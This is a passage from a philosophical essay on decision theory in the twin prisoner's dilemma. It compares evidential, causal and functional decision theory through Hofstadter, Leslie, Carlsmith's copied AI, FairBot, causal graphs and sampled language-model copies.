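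Oesterheld's wording is also ambiguous in places. He says that you have no causal influence over your copies, but also that rational players "determine" what the rational decision is. "Determine" can mean "find out" or "settle", and only "find out" fits Hofstadter's division example. When Oesterheld writes of determining the choice of all your copies, he seems to mean "settle", which is closer to Leslie's "quasi-causing" than EDT requires.

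### The symmetry fallacy

Many game theorists think Hofstadter's argument is a mistake. In a review of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the economist Ken Binmore calls it the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls that when he misbehaved as a child, his mother would ask him to suppose that everybody behaved like that. He would silently reply that he was not everybody. His behaviour wasn't going to affect anyone else's, so he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did.

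Hofstadter discards the two cells of the payoff table in which the players choose differently, because rational players will never end up there, and then picks the better of the remaining two. The game theorist objects that even if rational players choose alike, this doesn't tell you which choice they will make. To find that out, each player must compare cooperating with defecting while holding the other's choice fixed, and this comparison uses the discarded cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from dominance and then applies symmetry. Defecting dominates for one player, so by symmetry it dominates for the other, and two rational players both defect.

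Hofstadter replies that defecting undermines your reasons for defecting. In his example, you and your friend Jane have the same taste in music. You want to go to concert A but would love to hear about concert B, so you hope that Jane will go to B. Her report would be valuable because she hears music as you do, but that also means she will go to A. Similarly, the more closely the other player's reasoning resembles yours, the less sense it makes to defect in the hope that they will cooperate.

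This is a good answer to someone who defects in the hope of exploiting the other player, but a causal theorist need not have that hope. She can expect the other player to defect too, and take the thousand because it is better than nothing. Her expectation is consistent with both of them being rational. Hofstadter even says that the more convinced you are of your answer, whether C or D, the surer you should be that others will share it.

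Rational players choose alike, so either all cooperate or all defect, and Hofstadter selects cooperation because you would prefer everyone to cooperate. In long division, by contrast, a schoolgirl who would be paid more if everyone wrote 49 has no reason to think that 507 divided by 13 is 49. To complete the argument, Hofstadter needs a further principle, that you should judge each choice by what you would expect to get if you made it. This is EDT's principle, which causal theorists reject.

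EDT does not depend on Hofstadter's argument, but the objection affects the credences EDT uses. Suppose you are 99.9 percent sure that defecting is the rational answer, and you think each of you independently follows the rational answer 99 percent of the time. If you cooperated, the most likely explanation would be that you had made a mistake. The probability that the other player cooperates would be about 10 percent if you cooperated and 1 percent if you defected. That difference is too small for EDT to recommend cooperating in Hofstadter's game, but it is large enough in the running example, where cooperating is worth about $98,000 in expectation and defecting about $11,000.

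### People who choose the good sign

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, looked for evidential reasoning in ordinary people by testing whether they choose acts that indicate good outcomes but don't cause them. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in cold circulating water before and after exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they were in a study of athletics. The experimenters told some students that a healthy heart goes with greater tolerance of the cold after exercise, and told others the opposite. On the second trial, the students tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart.

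Most of them didn't think they had done this on purpose. Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology site, reports that 29 of the 38 denied it, and that 60 percent of those 29 believed they had a healthy heart. Only 20 percent of the nine who admitted it believed the same, according to another popular account, by Dinámicas Grupales.

This finding is closer to self-deception than to EDT. If you know that you are keeping your arm in the water to get a good result, the result tells you little about your heart, and EDT gives you no reason to do it. Cooperating with a twin is different, because your twin may have the same motive. You can know why you are cooperating and still take it as evidence that your twin will cooperate.

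The study's second experiment was closer to the twin case. Students read about an election whose result depended either on how many supporters of each side turned out or on voters with no party. More of them said they would vote in the first version, where their own voting could be a sign that like-minded people would vote too.

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, studied the prisoner's dilemma. Their participants played a series of one-round games for money on a computer. They faced the same dilemma in three versions: not knowing the other player's choice, knowing that the other had defected, and knowing that the other had cooperated.

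| What the participant knew | Participants who cooperated |
|---|---|
| **The other player had defected** | 3% |
| **The other player had cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the other player's choice** | 37% |

EDT can explain this pattern, because your cooperating can be evidence that the other player will too only while you don't know what they chose. Kindness or a sense of fairness can't easily explain it, since either should make people most willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated.

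Some of the cooperation in the dilemma may have another explanation. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), the same two psychologists argued that people are often reluctant to think through each possible outcome when they don't know which one is actual. *Non-consequential reasoning*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of people who would accept a second gamble if they knew they had won the first, or if they knew they had lost it, but decline when they don't know. EDT can't account for this, because accepting the second gamble is no evidence about whether they won the first. The psychologists found that the inconsistency disappeared when people became aware of what they would prefer in each case.

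Slightly more than half of people cooperate when they first play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, thinks they do so out of habit, following social norms they learned in everyday life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish one another. Most stop cooperating with practice against new opponents. In similar public goods games, about 90 percent of people end up contributing nothing. But this decline doesn't count against an evidential explanation, because players who have seen how others behave learn less about them from their own choices.

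Shafir and Tversky called the behaviour in their experiment "quasi-magical thinking". People who think magically believe they can influence an outcome, such as the roll of a die, by an act that has no causal link to it. Shafir and Tversky define quasi-magical thinkers as people who act as if they believed this but do not really believe it. Hammond connects the idea to EDT and calls it a form of "rational folly".

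The label may be accurate for some people. Morris, Sim and Girotto found in 1998 that people cooperated more often when the other player had not yet chosen than when that player had already chosen in secret. Your choice is equally good evidence of the other player's choice in either order, so this result suggests that some people have a vague sense of influencing the other player. But the label is unfair to someone who cooperates because of EDT. She acts as if she believed in such an influence, but for a different reason, and only someone who already accepts CDT will assume that her reason must be a mistake about causes.

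## The case that you control a replica without causing what it does

The philosophers John Leslie and Joe Carlsmith think that you control what your twin does without causing it, and that this gives you a reason to cooperate. An evidential theorist can also cooperate with her twin, but she need not think that her choice gives her any power over the twin.

### Leslie's double

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes his hand against it and feels flesh. The universe has two halves that mirror each other, and the flesh belongs to his double. Leslie infers that the universe is deterministic, since the double could not otherwise move exactly as he does. This doesn't trouble him, because he has never thought determinism incompatible with freedom.

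Leslie and his double can see and bump into each other, but they are causally independent in the respects that matter here. When Leslie sees a snake creeping up on his double, he knows that another snake is creeping up on him, and he fears that one. Each man runs because of his own fear. Similarly, when Leslie throws a stone at a bird, the double's own hand throws the other stone.

Yet by deciding to throw, Leslie can ensure that his double throws. He calls this "quasi-causing" and explains it with the conditional that if he were to throw, his double would too. He insists that this is more than giving himself evidence. Evidence would make him certain that the double will throw, whereas he claims to make the throw itself certain.

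Unlike causation, quasi-causation is reciprocal, so the double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw. It comes in degrees, and Leslie would take it into account even if a replica matched him only 60 percent of the time.

Quasi-causation can also run backwards in time. In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is Professor Laplace, who has been right about all of Leslie's twenty thousand previous choices. Laplace uses a computer model of Leslie and the boxes that runs faster than the real Leslie. If Leslie takes the thousand dollars, he quasi-causes the model to have taken its thousand earlier. Laplace sees what the model did and leaves the closed box empty, and this last step is ordinary causation. Leslie finds true backward causation too strange to accept, but backward quasi-causation needs only a replica that acts earlier.

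Quasi-causes don't compete with ordinary causes. Leslie describes several colonels, out of contact with one another, who all refuse to obey a disgusting order. Each refuses because of his training, or because of some basic decency that survived it. Because the colonels are alike in this way, each can be confident that he is quasi-causing the others to refuse.

### The replica and the actor

Leslie next imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica on a screen. If both confess, he gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither does, he gets a million. He tests the replica by biting his tongue, waving his arms anticlockwise, and lunging for the button while pretending to blow his nose. The replica does the same each time. According to the dominance argument, he should still confess, because confessing earns him an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does. Leslie thinks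 this argument wrongly treats the two choices as unconnected. They have no causal connection, but he thinks quasi-causation connects them just as effectively.

To support this, Leslie replaces the replica with an actor who tries to imitate you. Because the actor might slip, all four outcomes are possible, and confessing still looks better by a thousand minutes in each column of the payoff table. But it would be foolish to confess for that reason, since pressing your button would probably make the actor press his. Leslie says you could have good grounds for not confessing even if the actor made mistakes 49 percent of the time. He sees no reason to treat an equally unreliable replica differently, whether its errors come from an irregular power supply or from crude modelling.

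CDT also tells you not to confess in the actor example, because your choice affects his, just as studying affects whether a student passes her exam. But the example doesn't show that the dominance argument fails when the dependence is only quasi-causal. To show that, Leslie relies on his claim that quasi-causation is as good as causation for guaranteeing outcomes, which is what the causal theorist disputes.

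The two cases also differ in a way that Leslie's tests could not reveal. If someone grabbed your arm and forced it onto the button, the actor would copy the movement. A replica running independently would not, unless someone grabbed its arm too. Leslie chooses to do each of his tests, so they come from the nature that the replica shares. Much of the dispute between causal theorists and their opponents is over whether a choice is more like those tests or more like having your arm grabbed.

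### Two whiteboards

In Carlsmith's 2021 case, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and give both of you exactly the same inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. You are so far apart that not even light could carry news of one choice to the other player before they choose. Unless a computer malfunctions, you will both make the same choice, because the same program with the same input always produces the same output.

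If you want certain words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on your own. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you will fail, because your copy will have the same whims and try the same tricks. Tossing a coin won't help if the coin is part of the simulation, since your copy's coin will land the same way. Carlsmith concludes that for practical purposes you control what your copy writes. He thinks that anyone who reasons "even if he cooperates, I would do better to defect" has misunderstood the situation, because the outcome in which only one of you defects is not available.

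An outcome can be unavailable in this way even when the programs aren't copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses FairBot, a program that looks for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots with different length limits can cooperate with each other, although neither one's output has any causal effect on the other's. No program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, because FairBot would have had to prove something false. The link comes from FairBot's reasoning about its opponent's code, which it can read, rather than from any likeness between the players.

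Carlsmith also objects to the expected values that CDT uses. As *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out, CDT holds the probability that the other player cooperates fixed even when the players are identical deterministic agents. If you are 99 percent sure that your copy will defect, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But if you cooperate, you should expect $1 million, since your copy will have cooperated too. Changing the starting probability doesn't solve the problem, because no single probability is right for both options.

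A causal theorist can reply that these values aren't forecasts. Stalnaker's advice to bet against getting the million shows that someone can follow CDT and still make accurate predictions. On this view, the $10,000 measures how good cooperating would be with the other player's choice held fixed. This answers the charge of having false expectations, but it doesn't explain why you should choose by imagining outcomes that the description of the case rules out. The difficulty is greater here than in the running example, where the players have a 10 percent chance of choosing differently.

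Carlsmith doesn't think the copy has to be perfect. Small copying errors, some randomness, or hats of different colours might keep the two whiteboards from matching but still leave a strong correlation between the players' final choices. He would still cooperate if the authorities had changed the copy's values, so that you wanted a utopia and the copy wanted paperclips, provided the correlation and the gains from cooperation were large enough. Seeing a light that signals your copy has already chosen might weaken the correlation, since your copy saw no such light and some people act differently once they think the other choice is settled.

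Carlsmith admits that the sense of control is strongest when your copy will match you whatever you do and whatever your reason. Two slightly different players experimenting with play money might soon make different choices, even if they would make the same choice with real money. He thinks they should still cooperate when the money is real, because what matters is how well their choices match under those incentives. But under EDT, this is already a reason to cooperate, and it no longer depends on the experience of making your copy write whatever you like.

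### From "he will" to "I make it certain"

Leslie moves from "if I throw, he will throw" to "I make it certain that he throws", but the first claim is not enough to establish the second. In Hofstadter's example of the sealed envelopes, if you write 39, the envelopes will probably contain 39s. But they would contain 39s even if you carelessly wrote 49, so writing 39 doesn't ensure anything about them. To ensure that your double throws, it must also be true that he will hold back if you do. Leslie's double and Carlsmith's copy both meet this test.

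The meaning of the conditionals matters too. Lewis would accept them as indicatives, which let you infer from each of your choices what the double does. But Leslie needs the counterfactual "if I were to throw, he would". Suppose both of you in fact hold back. Lewis would evaluate the counterfactual by keeping the double as he was and changing only what happens on your side, so the double would still hold back. Leslie keeps the symmetry and changes both sides. He says the double could not fail to throw, "granted that he really was my double".

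Both are coherent ways to evaluate a counterfactual. In a universe that is symmetric by its nature, Leslie's may even be the more natural one, because a universe in which only you throw wouldn't be symmetric. But the story alone doesn't show that this is the right counterfactual for making decisions. Leslie thinks such stories get our intuitions "running properly", but someone could finish the story and still want to confess without contradicting herself.

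### Who controls whom?

Control normally runs in one direction, as when you control your hand but it doesn't control you. If you and your copy control each other equally, it is hard to see how either of you is in control.

Leslie accepts the symmetry and thinks it prevents double counting. He imagines an election in which all the Democrats are exactly alike in everything that affects whether they vote, so if one votes, all of them will. Each is therefore quasi-causally responsible for the entire Democratic vote, but the party doesn't gain a separate set of votes from each voter, because the relation is reciprocal. Leslie concedes that in real elections, his getting out of bed to vote may also quasi-cause some like-minded late risers to vote Republican. Carlsmith adds that neither copy is the other's puppet, because each is free to write whatever it likes, even though both will write the same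 thing.

That is a good reply if the question is what to do, because to compare your options you need to know what will accompany each of them, not who is in charge. But it gives up much of what people ordinarily mean by "control".

A critic may therefore suspect that "control" is only another word for correlation. Nozick had dismissed the influence in Newcomb's problem as an illusion. Leslie agrees that it isn't real influence, but says it can still be useful, as a fake diamond can. He also excludes accidental matches. If one man swallows twenty aspirins to cure himself and another does so to kill himself, neither quasi-causes the other's act, because their behaviour doesn't come from a basic similarity. Carlsmith's whiteboards suggest a further difference. Many correlations would break down if you tried to disrupt them, but the one between you and your copy survives everything you try.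 An evidential theorist can express the same difference in probabilities by saying that, whatever you write, the probability that your copy writes it too is 1.

Another objection is that the copy's own program and inputs fully explain what it writes, so there is nothing left for you to control. But earlier states of your program also explain what your hand writes, so if an earlier cause were enough to rule out control, you wouldn't control your hand either. This assumes, as Carlsmith and Leslie both do, that you can act freely in a deterministic world. The comparison defeats the objection, but it doesn't show that you control the copy, because your decision is one of the steps by which your program moves your hand and not one of the steps by which the copy's program moves the copy's hand.

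The most technical objection is that the copies could not have chosen differently from how they did. Suppose both defected. Given their program and their input, that result is as fixed as the answer to a division problem. Supposing that the same program cooperated on the same input is therefore a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. You can prove that your copy would have cooperated if you had, but you can also prove that it would have defected. Carlsmith rules out the two mismatched outcomes because they are impossible, but one of the matched outcomes is also impossible.

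The best reply is that you don't know which matched outcome will happen while you are deciding. The description of the case rules out the mismatched outcomes, but you can rule out a matched one only by working out what you will do. CDT also has to evaluate an option that the program will never choose, so the objection is not a reason to prefer CDT. But this reply depends on what you know, and it supports EDT's comparison of what you should expect given each choice. That comparison doesn't require Leslie's stronger claim that your copy *would* have cooperated if you had.

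### Does "control" add anything to EDT?

Carlsmith's notion of "control" adds little to EDT. In his argument against CDT, you compare the outcomes you should expect given each option, as EDT recommends. He leans weakly towards EDT over CDT, though he thinks EDT gives the wrong answer in some other cases. He has said he isn't attached to the word "control", but he keeps it to draw attention to how strange EDT's advice can be, particularly when it seems to involve choosing the past. The twin case can't show that his theory differs from EDT, since EDT also recommends cooperating there. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes an alternative to both EDT and CDT, describes the ability to cooperate with a twin as "nothing new".

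Leslie departs from EDT. He considers a smoking gene like Fisher's and imagines that you have an identical twin. He thinks your smoking can quasi-cause your twin to smoke, at least imperfectly, but can't quasi-cause your twin to have the gene or the disease. Quasi-causation links behaviour that has similar causes, but not the causes themselves. So Leslie would not tell you to give up smoking to avoid the gene. He could also side with CDT about John, the captive who can pay a dollar to make his red light a weaker sign of torture. John's paying may quasi-cause him to pay in the other round, but doesn't quasi-cause the coin to have landed heads.

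These are attractive verdicts, but Leslie's explanation of them is hard to maintain. Take Jeffrey's figures for Fisher's smoking gene, and assume that you and your twin share the gene but otherwise decide independently whether to smoke. Your smoking then changes the probabilities for your twin as follows:

| | If you smoke | If you don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| **Your twin smokes** | 67% | 53% |
| **Your twin gets cancer** | 9.3% | 2.5% |

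Both differences arise because your smoking is evidence that you and your twin have the gene. They disappear if you hold the gene fixed and remain if you let it vary with your choice. Leslie would call the first difference quasi-causation and the second an illusion, which requires letting the gene vary in the first row and holding it fixed in the second.

In the mirror universe, Leslie can avoid this problem by holding the symmetry itself fixed. Ordinary people who resemble each other have no such symmetry, only shared causes, and he says almost all actual quasi-causation is of this imperfect kind. His view therefore differs from EDT in substance, but he has not justified the difference. He would need a reason to let two players' shared reasoning vary with your choice while holding fixed a gene they share.

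## The case for choosing the output of the shared decision procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a reason to treat the reasoning you share with your twin differently from a gene you share. Your choice is the output of a decision procedure. Your twin runs the same procedure, so your twin's choice is its output too. The gene is not an output of that procedure, so you have no reason to suppose the gene would differ if the output did.

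In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will display 7336. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but what each displays depends on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that the results are identical "for logical rather than causal reasons".

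Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causal dependence but not coincidence. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written a different number if the calculator had displayed one. But when that calculator and another in Tokyo just happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

### Setting the output

To apply FDT to the twins, you go through these steps:

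1. Build a model of the situation with a variable F for the output of your decision procedure. Draw arrows from F to everything that depends on it, including your own act and your twin's.
2. Suppose that F is "cooperate". Change everything downstream of F to match, and leave the rest alone.
3. Work out how much you would expect to get.
4. Do the same for "defect".
5. Choose the output with the higher value.

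If the twins match perfectly, cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000, so you cooperate. The procedure has to consider its own output in order to produce it. This isn't circular, because the model only needs a variable for the output, and you can include that variable without knowing its value.

Writing V for how well things turn out and A for your act, the three theories maximise different expectations:

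- EDT: E(V | A = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(A = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(F = a))

The differences are easiest to see when the players' choices don't always match. Suppose again that the shared reasoning is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting, and that each player independently acts on it about 94.7 percent of the time, so their choices match nine times in ten.

| | What you suppose | Chance that the other player cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
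|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | You perform the act | 0.9 if you cooperate, 0.1 if you defect | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| **CDT** | Something sets your act and nothing else | 0.5 either way | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **FDT** | The shared reasoning favours the act | 0.947 if it favours cooperating, 0.053 if it favours defecting | About $947,000 | About $54,000 |

Under EDT, your act is evidence of what the shared reasoning favours, but it is imperfect evidence because you might have slipped. Under CDT, you suppose an act while cutting its link to the reasoning behind it. Under FDT, you suppose directly that the reasoning favours a particular act, and your act and the other agent's each follow from it with the same small chance of a slip.

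Causal theorists will object that defecting still earns an extra $1,000 whatever the other player does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes your act while holding fixed the procedure that produces it. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They add that each way of evaluating hypothetical choices has its own notion of dominance. If you hold fixed that the twins match, cooperating earns more. So neither CDT nor FDT gets independent support from its own version of the dominance argument.

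### Cases that separate the theories

EDT and FDT both favour cooperating with a twin, so distinguishing them requires a different case. In one such case, you have heard a rumour that your house has a termite infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and then writes to ask you for $1,000. She sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and you will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and you won't pay.

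Once the letter has arrived, paying means that you have no termites and refusing means that you do, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because the output of your procedure affects whether you get the letter but not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is t, someone who would pay expects to lose (1 − t) × $1,000 more than someone who would refuse. CDT also recommends refusing.

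The smoking gene is a less clear test. To apply FDT to it, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the gene acts by making people want to smoke, and that the smoker can't tell what she wants. Setting the output of her procedure then doesn't change her chance of having the gene, so she smokes. They admit that her ignorance is contrived and recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

FDT also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because a reliable predictor has something like a twin of you in her mind. A causal theorist can sometimes reach this result without FDT. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, you couldn't tell whether you were the real chooser or the simulated one. Your taking one box might then cause the predictor to fill it, so CDT would recommend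 taking one box. This argument doesn't carry over to the twins, because defecting gets you an extra $1,000 whichever twin you are.

### What the graphs say about causation

A causal graph represents events or quantities as points, with arrows running from causes to effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a second point for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, both the prediction and the act depend on this rule, which explains why they match even though no arrow connects them.

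In MacDermott and colleagues' example, you and your twin are agents with identical source code. You know the code will compile into the same decision rule for both of you, but you can find out what the rule does only by deciding. They show that two different graphs fit this description, depending on what it means to change your decision rule.

Changing your decision rule could mean changing only the compiled program inside your own machine. Your act would then change, but the act of your twin, whose program was compiled from the same source code, would not. This reading corresponds to a physical graph, in which the source code is a common cause of the two rules and neither rule affects the other. Changing your rule could also mean changing what the source code compiles into, wherever anyone compiles it. Your twin's rule would then change with yours, so the graph has an arrow from your rule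 to your twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal graph.

The arrows in the graph depend on what counts as changing a rule, so adding mechanisms to it doesn't settle whether the twins' link is causal. The standard theory of causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, uses the physical reading, on which the link is not causal.

Neither twin is special, so your twin could draw the same arrow in the logical graph in the opposite direction. This is odd if the graph's arrows represent causation, because whether one event causes another does not ordinarily depend on who draws the graph. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one might picture the twins' rules as causing each other, but they draw a single arrow because they are modelling the situation from one agent's point of view.

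On their analysis, FDT is CDT with two changes. You evaluate decision rules without first accounting for what you have observed (this is called being "updateless"), and you use the logical graph instead of the physical one. To separate these changes, they use a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if she predicts that you will leave the thousand behind when you see the million. The table shows what each theory recommends, where "transparent" means the case in which you can see the million.

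| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless CDT** | Take one box | Take one box | Defect |
| **EDT** | Take one box | Take both boxes | Cooperate |
| **FDT** | Take one box | Take one box | Cooperate |

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents who would leave the thousand dollars behind when they can see the million get $990,010 on average, while agents who would take the thousand as well get $11,000. Many people nonetheless find it absurd to leave the thousand behind.

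The twins' column shows that being updateless isn't enough for cooperation. Two causal decision theorists could each choose the best rule and still defect, because in the physical graph neither one's rule affects the other's. FDT's case for cooperating therefore depends entirely on the logical graph.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

As with Carlsmith's copies, a fixed procedure can't give a different output on the same input, so one of the two suppositions you compare under FDT is impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs a theory of such conditionals and that even its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

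MacDermott and colleagues describe a practical form of the same difficulty. You could in principle learn what EDT requires by observing how similar agents fare after each choice. An experimenter could learn what CDT requires by assigning choices to similar agents at random. But nobody can yet describe an experiment that would show what the world would be like if a function had a different output everywhere.

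Yudkowsky and Soares found that, in Newcomb's problem, you can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if you used a different procedure. The predictor forecasts what your actual procedure will do. To keep her forecast in line with your imagined choice, you would have to suppose that your actual procedure behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

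*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a more formal approach. A program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether there is a proof in arithmetic that a particular choice would lead to that outcome, and it makes the first choice for which there is a proof.

When this program plays against an exact copy of itself for Lewis's payoffs, the best outcome is $1,001,000, but there is no proof that either choice would lead to it. The next best is $1,000,000, and there is a proof that cooperating leads to it, because the copy runs the same code. So the program cooperates. It doesn't need a list of its copies, because it finds them through the proof.

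This approach goes wrong when the program evaluates a simpler agent. Suppose an agent always picks Low, which pays 1, although it could have picked Medium for 2 or High for 3. The program can prove that the agent doesn't pick Medium and, since anything follows from a contradiction, that the agent would get 3 if it did. The program may therefore list Medium as the agent's best choice. It avoids this error when evaluating itself, because if it could prove that it wouldn't make a certain choice, it would make that choice, and the proof would be false. So the method gives the right answer for the exact twins, but for a reason that doesn't generalise. It also can't handle probabilities, so it can't deal with twins who match nine times in ten. And it is a definition, not a practical program, because no computer can always determine whether a proof exists.

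Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also needs to answer only a narrow range of counterpossible questions, such as how a prediction of your choice would differ if your procedure had a different output. People already handle questions like that fairly well.

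The comparison with mathematicians helps while an agent doesn't know what she will choose. But an agent who follows FDT and understands it can be almost certain that she will cooperate, and she still has to evaluate defecting. She is then like a mathematician asking what would follow if a proved theorem were false, and mathematicians have no settled way to answer that.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is no better off, because it too requires a deterministic agent to imagine an act she won't perform. The parallel is only partial, because it is logically possible for a hand to move differently than it does, but not for a function to have a different output on the same input.

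### When two programs run the same procedure

An agent needs to know who shares its decision procedure before it can choose the procedure's output. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent if that algorithm were written in another programming language or deliberately disguised.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) raises the deeper problem that there may be no fact about whether two calculators run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of a number where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. If the sign means the same there as here, this calculator works out the negative of each answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it does the same sums as ours in a different notation. Nothing inside the calculator determines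 which description is right.

One reply is that FDT needs only dependence, not sameness. If 2 + 2 were 5, our calculator would display 5 and the foreign one would display −5, so both depend on the sum however you describe them. This reply is good when a simple rule connects the two outputs. It can also cover an opponent who copies your choice 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, since you can model their choice as depending on your procedure and on chance. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that an opponent's algorithm might correlate with yours without copying it or referring to it, and there is no general method for working out how such an opponent would respond.

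Judging by the original calculator example, two programs run the same procedure if they compute the same function, whatever their internal design. But two programs can agree on one problem and disagree on others. If your twin's program must match yours on every possible problem, you would no longer count as twins if you disagreed about some unrelated choice. If it only has to match on this problem, you share a procedure with anyone who makes the same choice, including someone who cooperates because a coin landed heads. FDT needs a standard between these two.

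### Two agents with slightly different approximations

Nobody can carry out FDT's full calculation in a realistic situation, so real agents would have to approximate it. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* considers two agents who approximate it in slightly different ways, perhaps because one has more computing power.

Each agent now runs a different function, so the model needs a separate variable for each. Both variables depend on the ideal theory, which is a common cause in the logical graph. Setting the output of your own approximation doesn't change the other agent's output. Defecting then gets you more whatever the other agent does, so FDT recommends it even if the two agents are nearly certain to choose alike.

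The essay's solution is to condition on your procedure's output instead of setting it. That output is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what the other agent will do. If the two agents' approximations of that theory are similar enough, both cooperate.

A defender of the original theory could point out that the two agents might be using exactly the same approximation. The essay argues that there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the chance of this is too small to matter. Whether it is too small depends on the payoffs. With Lewis's payoffs of a million and a thousand, FDT recommends cooperating if the chance that you share a procedure is more than one in a thousand. With Hofstadter's payoffs of $3, $1, $5 and $0, the chance must exceed a third, or as much as a half if you expect agents with other procedures to cooperate.

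Or perhaps both agents follow the ideal theory exactly on simple problems such as this one and approximate it only on harder ones. The essay objects that they would have to agree on which problems are simple. This objection depends on representing each agent's procedure as a single table of answers, so that changing one entry makes it a different procedure. If each problem had its own variable, the agents could share the variable for the twin dilemma even if they differed on other problems. But they would need to be facing the same problem in every relevant detail, and real agents rarely are.

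The essay also considers letting each agent suppose that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. Both agents' approximations depend on that theory, so both agents would then probably cooperate. But the essay's author isn't sure whether an agent who reasons this way really influences the other or only pretends to. She would be setting the output of a theory she does not run, which is hard to reconcile with choosing her own output.

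Conditioning works better here, but it brings FDT much closer to EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it requires no theory of logical causes. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a conditional version of FDT, but say they lack a definition of probabilities conditional on false logical statements.

### Two samples from one language model

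Copies of a language model show why the choice of variable matters. A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word at random. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine the probabilities. Two copies given the same prompt therefore have the same probability of cooperating, but one may cooperate while the other defects.

Suppose each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 1 and a lone defector gains 2. Cooperating costs a copy 1 point and gives the other copy 2. If each cooperates with probability p, each expects to get:

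p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p

The best shared probability p is therefore 1. But a copy produces only one sample when it answers, and doesn't choose p. What it can infer about the other copy from that sample depends on what it already knows about p.

| What a copy believes about p | Chance that the other copy cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
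| **It is 0 or 1, with equal probability** | 1 if this copy cooperates, 0 if it defects | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
| **Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely** | 2/3 if this copy cooperates, 1/3 if it defects | 0.33 | 0.67 | Defect |
| **It is exactly 0.9** | 0.9 either way | 0.8 | 1.8 | Defect |

EDT recommends cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that the other copy cooperates by more than half. In the second row, it raises it by only a third. In the third row, the copy already knows p, so its own answer tells it nothing about the other copy's. (A copy that acted on this advice would soon lose that knowledge, though. If every copy reliably reasoned from "p is 0.9" to defecting, p would be close to 0.)

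FDT's advice depends on what counts as the decision procedure. If it is the function that takes the prompt and gives a probability of cooperating, its output is p, and FDT recommends setting p to 1. But if it is the line of reasoning that one copy has written out before answering, the other copy may have written something different. The two copies are then like the agents with different approximations, and setting the output of one line of reasoning doesn't necessarily change the output of the other.

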